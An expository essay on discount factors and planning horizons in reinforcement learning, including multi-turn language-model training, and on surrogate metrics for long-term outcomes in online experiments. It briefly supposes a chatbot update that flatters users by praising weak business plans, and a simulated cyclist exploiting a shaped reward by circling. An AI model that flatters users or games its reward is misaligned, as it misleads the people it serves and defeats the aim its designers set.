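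### Shorter horizons when data is scarce

A short horizon can lead to better decisions even when the goal lies further away. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies a planner that estimates from data each action's reward and the state it leads to, then computes the best policy for that estimated model. The paper separates the true discount factor, which defines how good a policy is, from the one the planner uses.

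In a small dataset, an action may happen to have led to a good state two times out of two. The estimated model then gives that outcome a probability of 1, and a far-sighted planner may build a long plan on it. A planner with γ = 0 ignores where actions lead and takes the highest immediate reward, so for given rewards only one policy can come out best. With γ close to 1, in a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could come out best, depending on the estimated transitions. This increases the risk of overfitting, because there are more chances for a bad policy to look good by luck.

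The loss from planning with γ instead of the true discount factor γ* is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most:

R_max × [1/(1 − γ*) − 1/(1 − γ)] + [2R_max/(1 − γ)²] × √(log(2SAΠ/δ)/(2n))

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of candidate policies at γ, and n is the number of times the data includes each action in each state. The first term is the difference between the two effective horizons and shrinks as γ approaches γ*. The second is the loss due to the flukes. It contains the square of the effective horizon but falls only with the square root of n, so keeping it constant while extending the horizon from 10 to 100 steps requires at least 10,000 times as much data. This is a worst-case bound, and typical problems should need far less data.

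In 1,000 random problems with a true discount factor of 0.99, the best planning discount averaged less than 0.65, an effective horizon of under three steps, even with 50 recorded sequences of ten steps. The best value rose with the amount of data. Choosing the planning discount by cross-validation, which means planning on part of the data and scoring the plan on the rest, came close to the best fixed value at each sample size.

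Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a lower discount does inside temporal-difference learning. Training with γ instead of γ* produces exactly the same sequence of updates as training with γ* and adding a penalty of

[(γ* − γ)/(2γ)] × V(s)²

after rescaling the rewards and the learning rate. The penalty pulls extreme predictions towards zero, much as other statistical methods shrink estimates that rest on little data. In their simulations, a lower discount helped most when data was scarce, when it covered all states about equally, and when the process was slow to forget its starting state.

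User data meets these conditions only in part. Logs contain far more data from heavy users than from occasional ones, and the penalty is weakest for states that rarely occur, where it would help predictions most. Habits also make past experience affect users for longer. This increases the noise that a lower discount can remove, but it also means the discount leaves out more of an action's effects.

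### What review datasets can test

A longer horizon also does worse if there are no long-term effects to find. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems*, checked this on four public collections of film ratings that researchers often use to test reinforcement learning for recommenders: EachMovie, two versions of MovieLens, and Netflix. They trained a model on each collection to simulate users' ratings, then let recommenders interact with the simulated users for 40 steps.

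A greedy recommender that always picked the film with the highest predicted rating had the highest average reward on three of the four datasets and came a close second on the fourth. The margins were small, such as 4.69 against 4.66 on Netflix. When Lee and colleagues raised the discount factor of the reinforcement learning methods from 0 to 0.99, the average reward gradually fell, even though they measured it over all 40 steps.

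They then searched for better sequences of recommendations, keeping the ten most promising at each step. The greedy choice achieved between 98.4% and 99.8% of the reward of the best sequence found. In these simulations, one recommendation hardly affected the ratings of later ones, so counting later rewards added noise and almost no information. The search could have missed better sequences, but the result fits the decline at higher discount factors.

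The finding is more about the benchmarks than the users. A film rating is an immediate reaction, and these datasets don't record whether a bad run of recommendations made someone cancel. Planning for retention therefore can't show an advantage on them, and a method that scores well may still be unable to plan for the long term. Lee and colleagues recommend comparing greedy choices with a longer search before using a dataset to test long-term planning, and always including a greedy recommender among the methods compared.

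### Two reasons to discount

A discount factor can express a preference or serve as a statistical tool. A company may value a benefit next year less than the same benefit today, or it may value both equally and discount only because distant rewards are noisy. The formula is the same in both cases, but the appropriate discount factor is very different.

An interest rate of 5% a year corresponds to a daily discount factor of about 0.99987 and an effective horizon of 20 years. A daily factor of 0.99 makes a benefit today worth 39 times as much as the same benefit a year from now. Few companies would defend that as a preference, so a factor like 0.99 makes sense mainly as a way to reduce noise.

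A company that discounts to reduce noise should raise γ as it collects more data or improves its value function, and should judge the resulting policy by its undiscounted results. Schulman and colleagues, for example, train their robots with γ below 1 but measure the total undiscounted reward. If the discount instead expresses a preference for earlier rewards, it shouldn't depend on the amount of data, and the evaluation should use it too. If nobody records the reason for discounting, a γ that an engineer chose to stabilize training can end up determining how much weight the company gives to its users' future.

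### Early rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Another response to late rewards is reward shaping, which adds earlier rewards to guide the system towards the goal. These can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist earned a reward for riding towards a goal but received no penalty for riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles near the start.

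Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to each step from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole sequence, each state's potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so in the long run only −Φ(s₀) remains, where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state. The system's actions don't affect this term, so every action's long-term value falls by the same amount and the best action doesn't change. Without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best action unchanged.

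Klassen gives the example of a road on which each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step forward, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so an agent can go back and forth forever and gain 1 per round trip. With potentials that rise by 3 per step forward (and γ = 1), a step back also loses the bonus of 3, so a round trip loses 2, as it does without shaping.

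The ideal potential is the value function. Each action's shaped reward would then include its long-term consequences, so a system with γ = 0 would choose correctly. Generalized advantage estimation does this approximately, since each δ is a reward shaped with V.

A reward for clicks does not have this form. A user who clicks on ten misleading headlines and ends up just as interested in the product as before produces ten rewards, although the potential has not changed. If Φ were the number of clicks so far and γ were 0.99, each click would add 0.99 to the reward immediately and subtract 0.01 on every later day. The discounted sum of those subtractions is exactly 0.99, so they would eventually cancel the whole reward. Ordinary rewards for clicks, thumbs-ups or accepted edits are never cancelled in this way. Training on these rewards changes which policy is best unless they happen to rank policies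 the same way the long-term outcome does. Clicks can still help as inputs to a value function, which can learn that some kinds of click precede a user's departure.

### Horizons in training language models

For a language model, the designer must first decide what counts as a step. If each token (a word or part of one) is a step and γ = 0.99, whatever follows a 500-token reply has less than 1% of its full weight, so the user's next message hardly matters. Some methods therefore treat a whole reply as one step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how such training assigns credit, describes several such methods. *VETTA* (2026) combines value estimates for replies with estimates for tokens.

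Standard training from human feedback rewards each reply on its own. *CollabLLM* (2025) instead simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible reply and scores the whole conversation, so a clarifying question can earn credit for the better answer it leads to. Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, trained a model to support distressed users, played by a simulator that tracked each user's emotional and cognitive state. The reward for a reply was the improvement in that state one, two or three turns later. The number of turns is a compromise, because measuring after one turn can miss delayed effects, while waiting longer mixes in the effects of later replies.

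A good value function would allow longer horizons, but *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that such functions are hard to train on conversations because user behavior varies so much. Feedback on each turn may help even without a value function. In *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models*, Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2025) improved a model's instructions by having a second model comment on its conversations. They tested this on a database task where users revealed their request bit by bit. Average accuracy across five models rose from 33% to 41% when the second model commented on each turn and predicted how the conversation would end, and to 39% when it commented on the finished conversation.

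Tasks done with software tools allow a cleaner test, because a program can check the result. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs each task's final checks after every turn and sets the reward to the change in the share that pass. If the task is to move one alarm and switch off two others, the agent gains reward for each alarm it sets correctly and loses that reward if it undoes the change. This is nearly potential-based shaping, except that the agent keeps its credit for partial progress at the end. Ma and colleagues show that a successful attempt still always scores higher than a failed one. On the standard test, rewarding each turn for its own progress gave a completion rate 2 to 6 percentage points higher than adding the same total to the whole attempt.

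They also compared discount factors. Training without a discount (γ = 1) gave better results at all three model sizes. With γ = 0.95, for example, a success on turn 30 gives the first turn only 23% of the credit that an immediate success would. Because discounting reduces the reward for longer attempts, agents trained with it learned to make shorter ones and failed more of the hard tasks. *EPO* (2025) also trains agents without a discount, while *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) discounts later turns, citing traditional practice in reinforcement learning.

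The benefit of γ = 1 in *ProCredit* is consistent with the case for short horizons when data is scarce. Its attempts had a fixed maximum length, the checks were exact, and the agent could try each task repeatedly, so late rewards were much less noisy than a user's decision to cancel a subscription. In all these experiments, the horizon ends with the conversation or the task, so a simulation of the dog-bowl conversation could run for ten more turns and still end before the woman had shipped her first bowl.

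## When a short-term measure can stand in for a long-term outcome

A company that can't wait six months for a result can try to predict it from what users do in the first week. Medical researchers have the same problem. A cancer trial may take years to show whether a drug saves lives, but a scan can show within months whether a tumour has shrunk. Medical researchers call such an early measure a surrogate, and online platforms have adopted the researchers' conditions for when a surrogate can replace the outcome.

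### Prentice's criterion

A surrogate needs more than a strong correlation with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. In practice, this means that among patients with the same surrogate history, the death rate must not depend on the treatment:

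λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is the death rate at time t, S is the surrogate's history up to then, and x is the treatment. The surrogate must also help to predict the death rate, because otherwise a difference in the surrogate would not indicate a difference in the death rate.

Suppose the surrogate is whether the tumour has disappeared. The condition fails if one of the drugs has life-threatening side effects, because the deaths they cause don't depend on what happens to the tumour. It can also fail if one drug shrinks many tumours without eliminating them, because the surrogate treats those tumours the same as ones that didn't shrink.

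Whether a measure is a good surrogate depends on which treatments are being compared. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease for comparing blood pressure drugs, but Prentice considered it unsuitable for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

The simplest surrogate is an early measurement of the outcome. In Prentice's example, deaths in the first two years can replace total deaths if the treatment no longer affects death rates after that. Sigerson and colleagues call the online equivalent an autosurrogate and report that more elaborate predictions often do no better. But some outcomes have no obvious early version. A two-week test can't measure monthly active users, and few people book a holiday in any given week.

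### The surrogate index

Prentice's criterion concerns whether an effect exists, not how large it is. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a way to estimate its size by combining two datasets. The old data contain users' short-term measures and their long-term outcomes, but no record of the treatment. The new experiment records the treatment and the short-term measures, but the outcomes are not in yet. The method has three steps:

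1. In the old data, fit a model that predicts the outcome Y from the short-term measures S and from what the company knew about each user beforehand, X. This prediction is the surrogate index, μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X].
2. Calculate the index for every user in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's.

For example, the old data might show that six-month retention rises by 5 percentage points for each active day in the first week and by 10 points if the user follows another account. In the new experiment, the treatment group averages 0.2 more active days, but the share who follow another account is 3 points lower. The estimated effect on retention is 5 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.03 = 0.7 points. The weights come from the old data, so nobody has to judge whether the extra active days make up for the lost follows.

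The estimate equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions. W is the treatment, and P is the dataset a user belongs to. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar | means "among users with the same".

The first condition is random assignment, possibly after adjusting for X. It would fail if a company let people opt in to a redesigned app, because the keenest users would switch, and they would have stayed longer anyway.

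Surrogacy is Prentice's condition, W ⊥ Y | S, X. It means that among users with the same short-term measure S and the same pre-treatment characteristics X, the long-term outcome Y does not depend on the treatment W. Suppose an update makes a chatbot praise weak business plans. People send as many messages in the first week as before, but some lose money on their plans and leave in the sixth month. Surrogacy fails here if S is the number of first-week messages, because two users with the same S and X would have different chances of staying if they had different versions of the chatbot.

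Comparability, P ⊥ Y | S, X, requires the short-term measures to predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets. If the company began sending everyone daily reminders after it collected the old data, an active day now shows less interest than it did then, and the old weight of 5 points is too high.

Researchers can guarantee random assignment in the experiment, but they can't use the two datasets to check the other assumptions, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Using several surrogates makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index built from data on informative advertisements, where many of the people who clicked went on to buy. A misleading advertisement gets clicks without creating any interest in the product, so an index based on clicks alone would overrate it. Adding time spent on the seller's website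 would reduce the error. However, the experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted distrusted indices with many inputs, because decision-makers want to know why an index changed.

### Why the intervals are narrow

When the assumptions hold, the index can be more precise than the outcome itself. The variance of the outcome has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(μ(S, X)) + E[Var(Y | S, X)]

The second part is everything that happens to people for reasons the surrogates and X don't capture, such as moving house or losing a job. Under surrogacy, it contains no information about the treatment, so the index can leave it out.

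In the earlier example of year-long retention, the outcome had a variance of 0.24 and the first-week prediction had a variance of 0.04. With 10,000 users per group and plenty of old data, a 95% confidence interval for the effect would be ±1.4 percentage points using the real outcomes and ±0.55 using the predictions.

If surrogacy fails, the part of retention that the index leaves out also contains some of the effect. Suppose the change lowers retention by one point, entirely through something that first-week behaviour doesn't reflect. The index's estimates would then centre on zero, and its interval would contain the true effect only about 6% of the time. Worse surrogates make the interval narrower. If first-week behaviour explained only 1% of the variance in retention, the interval would shrink to ±0.14 points, although the index would contain almost no information about who stays. Sigerson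 and colleagues warn that such precision can destroy trust when a later result contradicts it.

Athey and colleagues derive the size of the error. Let ρ be the share of users in the treatment group and ρ(S) that share among users with surrogate values S. Leaving out X for simplicity, an index that violates only surrogacy misses an effect of:

E[(E[Y | S, treated] − E[Y | S, control]) × ρ(S)(1 − ρ(S)) / (ρ(1 − ρ))]

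The first factor is the effect that remains among users with the same surrogate values. The second is close to 1 when the treatment hardly moves the surrogates, as in most product experiments, so the index misses nearly all of that remaining effect. Comparability errors, by contrast, are small in absolute terms when the surrogates hardly move, but a weight twice as large as it should be still doubles the estimated effect.

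### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomized trial in Riverside followed participants for nine years, and the programme raised the average employment rate over that time by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and fitted an index to data on people in three other places, ignoring who had received the programme there.

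With six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records as surrogates, the index gave an effect of 6.1 points, with a standard error about 35% smaller than the nine-year comparison's. The effect on employment during those six quarters was 11.7 points, almost twice the long-term figure, because the programme's benefits faded. The index used data from the other places to estimate how strongly early employment predicts later employment. With only one quarter of records, it gave an effect of 1.1 points.

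Because the full data existed, the researchers could also test the assumptions. Among people with the same first-quarter records, the programme still made a difference of 5.2 points, so surrogacy clearly failed. With six quarters of records, the remaining difference was 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. Comparability failed even with six quarters, because people in Riverside did about 1.1 points worse than similar people elsewhere, a gap too large to be due to chance. The estimate may have stayed accurate because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels when the method subtracts one group from the other.

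The result depended heavily on the assumptions. The six-quarter data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points without the surrogacy assumption, and from −7.6 to +19.4 points without the comparability assumption. The test was also fairly favourable, because the surrogates included early readings of the outcome and covered a sixth of the nine years. A company that predicts a six-month outcome from one week of data has much less information.

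### The surrogate paradox

A change can improve a surrogate and harm the outcome even though the two are positively related. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, describe how this could happen at a subscription service, and some invented numbers show the arithmetic:

| Users | Share of all users | Change in daily use | Change in retention |
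|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 80% | +10 minutes | 0 |
| At risk of leaving | 20% | −5 minutes | −4 points |
| Everyone | 100% | +7 minutes | −0.8 points |

Average use rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 minutes, while retention falls by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 percentage points, so 8,000 more of every million users leave. If retention in the service's records is 0.1 points higher for each extra minute of use, an index based on minutes would predict a gain of 0.7 points.

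In this example, each lost minute lowers retention by 0.8 points among at-risk users, while extra minutes make no difference for loyal users. More use doesn't harm anyone, but average minutes are a poor guide to retention because use rises among loyal users and falls among those at risk.

A company that can identify the people at risk can avoid the error by fitting the index separately for each group. The prediction is then 0 for the loyal users and −4 points for the rest, which gives the correct average of −0.8. The grouping has to use information from before the experiment, because the change may affect anything measured later. Practitioners consider sign reversals rare, but a company that looks only at average minutes would not notice one.

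### Confounding between early and later use

Short-term and long-term use are also correlated for reasons unrelated to the product. Bibaut and colleagues give the example of free time, which makes people watch more now and makes them more likely to keep a subscription.

Suppose people with little free time watch 20 minutes a day and 50% of them stay, while people with a lot of free time watch 60 minutes and 70% stay. An index fitted to these records gives each minute a weight of 20/40 = 0.5 percentage points. If an extra minute actually adds only 0.1 points, watching accounts for 4 of the 20 points and free time for the other 16. For a change that adds four minutes, the index would predict a gain of 2 points, when the real gain is 0.4.

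Random assignment doesn't solve this. It ensures that the change caused the four extra minutes, but the weight still comes from comparing people who chose how much to watch. Surrogacy fails even if the change affects retention only through minutes. Among users who watched 40 minutes, those in the treatment group would have watched 36 without the change, so they tend to have less free time than those in the control group. At the same number of minutes, the treatment group is therefore less likely to stay.

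*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on the music service Pandora that randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. The highest level had more than twice as many ads as the lowest. Sigerson and colleagues report that the experiment was also used to check methods that estimate long-term effects without using the random assignment, including detailed controls for differences between users and comparisons of the same users over time. These methods often gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign.

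That comparison was about the effect of ads, not a surrogate index, but an index fitted to ordinary records relies on the same kind of inference. A biased index can still lead to good decisions. At the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe, participants from two organizations said that effects on their indices correlated strongly with effects on the long-term outcomes. But few companies have enough long experiments to check this well.

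### Indirect measures of the hidden cause

If a company had recorded free time, it could remove the confounding by including free time in X. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) shows how to use two kinds of indirect measure instead. Hung and Chen call both kinds proxies, but the measures stand in for the hidden cause rather than the goal.

One of the two required variables is a noisy measure of the hidden cause, such as the answer to a sign-up question about leisure hours. Neither the change nor short-term behaviour can affect it, and both datasets must contain it. The other variable is needed only in the old data. It may depend on the hidden cause and on short-term behaviour, but it must have no separate connection to the outcome. Time spent on an unrelated app in the same week might qualify.

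Controlling for the sign-up answers alone would remove only part of the confounding, because people estimate their leisure hours badly. The method corrects for these errors by using the other measure as a second indicator of free time. In data from Job Corps, an American training programme, the method closely matched the experimental results in set-ups where the standard index was biased.

The method still assumes that the change has no effect that bypasses the surrogates. Hung and Chen point out that such an effect can't be estimated from data in which treatment and outcome never appear together. A company also can't directly check whether its two measures meet the conditions, because the conditions refer to something nobody has observed.

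### Learning from past experiments

Large platforms that have measured both short-term and long-term effects in many past experiments can also study how the two are related across experiments. Differences in users' free time don't distort the true effects, because random assignment gives both groups the same amount on average. Each past experiment serves as an instrumental variable, which means it changes the surrogate at random and affects the outcome only through the surrogate.

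The obvious method is to plot each experiment's long-term effect against its short-term effect and fit a line. But both effects come from the same users and so share some noise, and this correlated measurement error biases the slope. Let T be the variance of the true short-term effects, N the variance of the noise in their measurements, β the true effect of a minute, and b the misleading slope across users. With many experiments, the fitted slope approaches:

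(βT + bN) / (T + N)

The fitted slope is a weighted average of the true slope, β, and the confounded one, b. With β = 0.1, b = 0.5 and three times as much noise as true variation, it is (0.1 + 1.5)/4 = 0.4. Adding more experiments of the same size doesn't reduce the bias, and making each one four times as large only lowers the slope to 0.27. Bibaut and colleagues note that two-stage least squares, the standard method for instrumental variables, is equivalent to this regression and has the same bias. A company can see the problem by randomly reassigning its users to imaginary treatment and control groups. The fitted slope would be about 0.5 even though there are no true effects.

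Experiment splitting removes the shared noise. The company randomly divides the users of each past experiment into halves A and B, which have the same true effects but independent noise. It then calculates:

slope = Σ(short-term effect in A × long-term effect in B) / Σ(short-term effect in A × short-term effect in B)

The noise averages out of both sums, which leaves βT/T = β. The denominator must also use both halves. An ordinary regression of B's long-term effects on A's short-term effects would avoid the shared noise, but the noise in A would shrink the slope to 0.1/7, or about 0.014. Bibaut and colleagues generalize this ratio to several surrogates and more than two parts of the data. Their estimator is a version of the jackknife instrumental variable estimator, which predicts each part from the others.

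Another fix is to estimate the shared noise and subtract it, as Tripuraneni and colleagues did for their composite proxy. In the example, this changes 1.6/4 = 0.4 to (1.6 − 1.5)/(4 − 3) = 0.1. A company can also fit the line only to experiments with large effects, where noise matters less, but Sigerson and colleagues warn that the result then depends on outliers.

All of these methods need many long experiments. Estimating a separate weight for each surrogate takes at least as many experiments as there are surrogates, and far more if most of the experiments had little effect. They also don't remove every cause of the surrogate paradox. Suppose past changes in the earlier example added one minute for everybody. The correct slope for those changes would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 points per minute, and the prediction for the new change would be +1.1 points instead of −0.8. To rule this out, Bibaut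 and colleagues assume, roughly, that a minute's effect on retention doesn't depend on the hidden traits that influence how a user responds.

Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, extend the splitting method to curved relationships. This could help if the people at risk are mainly light users, because a curve can give each extra minute more weight when someone watches very little. They also allow for some effects that bypass the surrogates. For instance, a change might reduce trust, which logs do not record. Complaints to customer support could reveal that loss, even if the complaints themselves don't cause anyone to leave. Including complaints would then improve the prediction, provided that such measures reflect the missing effect well enough.

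### Changes that stay in place

The surrogate index suits a treatment that ends before the company measures the surrogates, but a new ranking algorithm usually stays in place after that. Even if two people behave identically in the first week, from day 8 one still sees the new feed and the other the old one. Knowing which feed each person sees therefore helps predict who will be active in six months, even after accounting for their first-week behavior, so the surrogacy assumption fails. Measuring more things in the first week can't fix this, because the later exposure hasn't happened yet.

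A simple model shows how much a one-week measurement can understate a six-month effect. With the old feed, an active user has a 1% chance of lapsing each day and a lapsed user has a 3% chance of returning, so 75% of users are active in the long run. The new feed raises the daily chance of lapsing to 1.2%. The share of active users falls by 0.9 points after a week, to 74.1%, and by 3.6 points after six months.

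Now suppose the company uses data from the old feed to fit an index that predicts activity on day 180 from activity on day 7. Activity on day 7 makes a difference of only about 0.1 points by day 180 there, because people have had months to lapse and return. The index therefore estimates an effect of practically zero, which would be correct if the company withdrew the new feed after a week. The plain effect on day 7 is also too small, but it has the right sign and is about a quarter of the right size.

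Sigerson and colleagues point to methods that extrapolate by assuming a Markov structure, in which a user's current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. In the example, the company would estimate the daily chances of lapsing and returning within the treatment group, then project them forward to get the correct 3.6 points. This resembles learning a value function for the new policy. The projection works only if those chances stay the same after the first week and the recorded state omits nothing important, so novelty effects or differences in free time can make it wrong.

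Systems that learn from their users raise another difficulty because the treatment keeps changing. A recommender that trains on each day's clicks will be a different system in six months. Sigerson and colleagues list how to evaluate such treatments as an open problem.

### A reservoir of past experiments

A company can partly avoid this problem by using past experiments that left their changes in place, because the long-term effects in those experiments already include the continued exposure. If earlier changes had worked like the new feed in the example, it could learn from them that the effect after six months is about four times the effect on day 7.

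Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, used 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to develop a method that predicts an experiment's effect on day 55 from its daily effects on days 6 to 19. For each new experiment, the method finds the past experiments whose early effects followed the most similar course, regardless of how large the effects were, and fits a regression on these matches alone.

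The same data allowed a joint test of surrogacy and comparability. If both hold and the relationships are linear, early values should predict later ones the same way for control-group averages and for treatment effects. The two relationships differed (p = 2.3 × 10⁻⁵). Predicting treatment effects directly does not require the two relationships to match.

Hartog and colleagues imitated real use by using sets of 50 to 140 experiments to predict the results of the next 50. Their method had smaller errors than methods that predict each group's average outcome and then take the difference between groups. They had no data on individual users, so they could not compare their method with the standard surrogate index, only with versions that work on group averages.

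The theory behind the method assumes that experiments are large enough to make noise from individual users negligible. In smaller experiments, the regression has the same correlated measurement error as the simple line across experiments. The DoorDash test would not expose this, because it scored predictions against measured effects on day 55, which share some of their noise with the early measurements. Matching also always returns the nearest past experiments, even if none of them is close. A company testing a more flattering chatbot might get 50 matches with similar first-week results, none of which affected what users did with their savings.

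## How often short-term and long-term effects disagree

On large platforms, early results usually have the same sign as long-term effects, so companies have less need for a surrogate index. The known exceptions mainly involve quality, trust and habit, which change too slowly for a short test to detect.

### Where early and late results agree

Netflix tests its personalization algorithms by randomly assigning members to either a control group or one of several new versions. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared two-week estimates of long-term results with the actual results for 1,098 such versions from 200 tests. The long-term outcome was a daily measure of each member's behaviour, averaged over 63 days. They predicted this average from the measure's values on the first 14 days, using a model fitted to either members' records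 from before the test or data from a similar test.

They then applied the same launch rule to both estimates. A version qualified if its effect was positive and statistically significant. The two estimates led to the same conclusion (better, worse or no clear difference) for about 95% of versions. Of the versions that qualified at two weeks, 79% also qualified at two months. Of those that qualified at two months, 65% had qualified at two weeks. No version that qualified at two weeks was significantly harmful at two months.

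Shorter tests miss about a third of the good changes, but a company can run more of them. A company that catches 65% of its good changes needs 1/0.65, or about 1.5, times as many tests to launch the same number. Cutting the test length from two months to two weeks allows up to four times as many. Zhang and colleagues conclude that shorter tests are probably better overall, provided that extra tests cost little and the additional ideas are as good as the current ones.

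Microsoft had a similar experience. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) "could not find a single experiment" in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other (quoted by Sigerson and colleagues). Most participants at the industry workshop also considered reversals rare. They thought the public literature exaggerates how common they are because a reversal makes a more interesting story.

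Early signals have also proved useful for a much larger change, from chronological feeds to ranked ones. Most social media feeds rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, the chance that a user will click, comment or share. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that in experiments, such feeds typically have 1% to 9% more daily users in the long term than chronological feeds, and people spend at least 10% more time on them. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the ranking formulas in these experiments also included many terms for things other than engagement. The experiments therefore don't show what ranking by engagement alone would do.

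### Reversals and slow effects

Facebook once tested sending people only a few notifications, chosen for relevance (company blog *Analytics at Meta*, 2022). Use of the app fell at first. The data scientists running the test had a hunch that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more, so they kept it going for a year, and the loss gradually became a gain. They attributed this to people opening the app more often of their own accord when they had fewer interruptions.

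Facebook also ranks posts by quality, for example by demoting clickbait and links to "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. In another experiment, it gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of these quality terms. After one month, Cunningham and colleagues report, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. The terms for clickbait and ad farms made the biggest difference. After two years, the group was less active than other users.

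The one-month figure comes from a leaked internal document, and the two-year result from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. *The Unbearably High Cost of Cutting Trust & Safety Corners* (Motyl and Ellingson, 2024) describes the same pattern in a series of Meta experiments that lasted at least two years. Many users without protection from harmful content became less engaged or quit, while those with the strongest protection became more engaged. Ellingson led teams at Facebook and Instagram, but the article gives no numbers and may partly describe the experiment in Horwitz's book.

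YouTube had the opposite experience when it began demoting sensationalist, tabloid-style videos. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but that after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group without the change. YouTube's own account, *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), reports a gain of 0.5% over two and a half months and doesn't mention the early loss. Both accounts come from Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building the system, so they aren't independent. If they are right, a company that judged the change only by watch time after three weeks would have rejected it, even though it later increased watch time.

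Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, deliberately made the results worse for some users. At first, these users put more effort into rewording their searches to complete the same tasks, but they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often. A company that judged success by the number of searches could easily have mistaken the early effect for an improvement.

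Google studied a slow effect of this kind in its advertising. People who see many ads, or poor ones, can learn to ignore them, which researchers call ad blindness. In Google's experiments on the number of ads, the effect grew quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly exponentially. On mobile phones, it was still growing after many weeks. Extra ads bring in money immediately, so a short test captures most of the benefit but only part of the ad blindness.

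### Why these effects take time

People choose what to click before they know whether it is any good. Cunningham compares this to a market where people choose apples only by their looks, so growers supply good-looking apples with no flavor. The first impression is most of the value of a joke or a photo, but much of a news story's value depends on whether it is true.

Cunningham illustrates the problem with a model of headlines. Honest publishers use only true headlines, while dishonest ones use whatever attracts clicks. A headline is worth s to the reader if it is true and nothing if it is false. Readers can see s but not whether the headline is true. In equilibrium, all headlines below some level κ are true, and above that level the share of true ones is κ/s. A headline with s = 2κ is therefore true half the time, and one with s = 4κ a quarter of the time. The average value of a click is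 s × κ/s = κ in both cases, so readers click on both equally often. A platform therefore can't tell from clicks which headline is more reliable, although removing the false stories would make readers better off.

One false headline rarely makes anyone leave. People have to be disappointed several times before they expect less of a feed, and the platform's activity figures change only when they start skipping visits. Improvements also take time to affect these figures, because people must first notice that the feed has become better or get used to opening it without a reminder.

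Short-term and long-term effects can agree even for content that platforms consider harmful. Cunningham writes that "sensitive" content, such as nudity, abuse and extremely partisan politics, often increases both engagement and retention, so demoting it can reduce activity in the long run as well. The reversals at Facebook and YouTube concern content that disappoints people, which is only some of the content that might be bad for them.

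The workshop identified two other areas where reversals are more common. Games that push purchases too hard can raise revenue at first and then lose it as players leave. Results of price tests for things people book in advance, such as holiday rentals, can also reverse, even when trust is not a factor. The best price for a night depends on how far ahead people are booking, and a short test covers only part of the booking period.

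### Changes in size and changes in sign

Effects change size much more often than they change sign. Many shrink because people try a new button for its novelty, then lose interest. Most workshop participants considered such novelty effects common but disagreed about whether they change many decisions. One platform ignores the first few days of data to avoid them. At Pinterest, a badge that alerted people to new activity raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but the gain later fell to 2.5%.

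Other effects grow over time. In Pandora's advertising experiment, effects after a year could be more than twice as large as after two months. When YouTube made its home page recommendations more varied, more people watched something each day, and the effect was still growing after more than four months. On social media, changes to ranking take about a month to reach half of their final effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a one-week test measures about 15% of it on the last day, a two-week test 28% and a nine-week test 77%. Even if the sign is right, an error of that size matters when the company has to weigh the benefit against a drawback, such as more computing.

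A reversal can occur when a change has a quick effect in one direction and a slower, larger one in the other. Suppose more sensational recommendations immediately raise activity by 1%, but a loss of trust eventually lowers it by 1.5%, with half of that loss arriving in the first 30 days. The effect on day t, in percent, is then:

1 − 1.5 × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

| Day | Effect on that day | Average effect since the start |
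|---|---|---|
| 7 | +0.78% | +0.88% |
| 14 | +0.59% | +0.78% |
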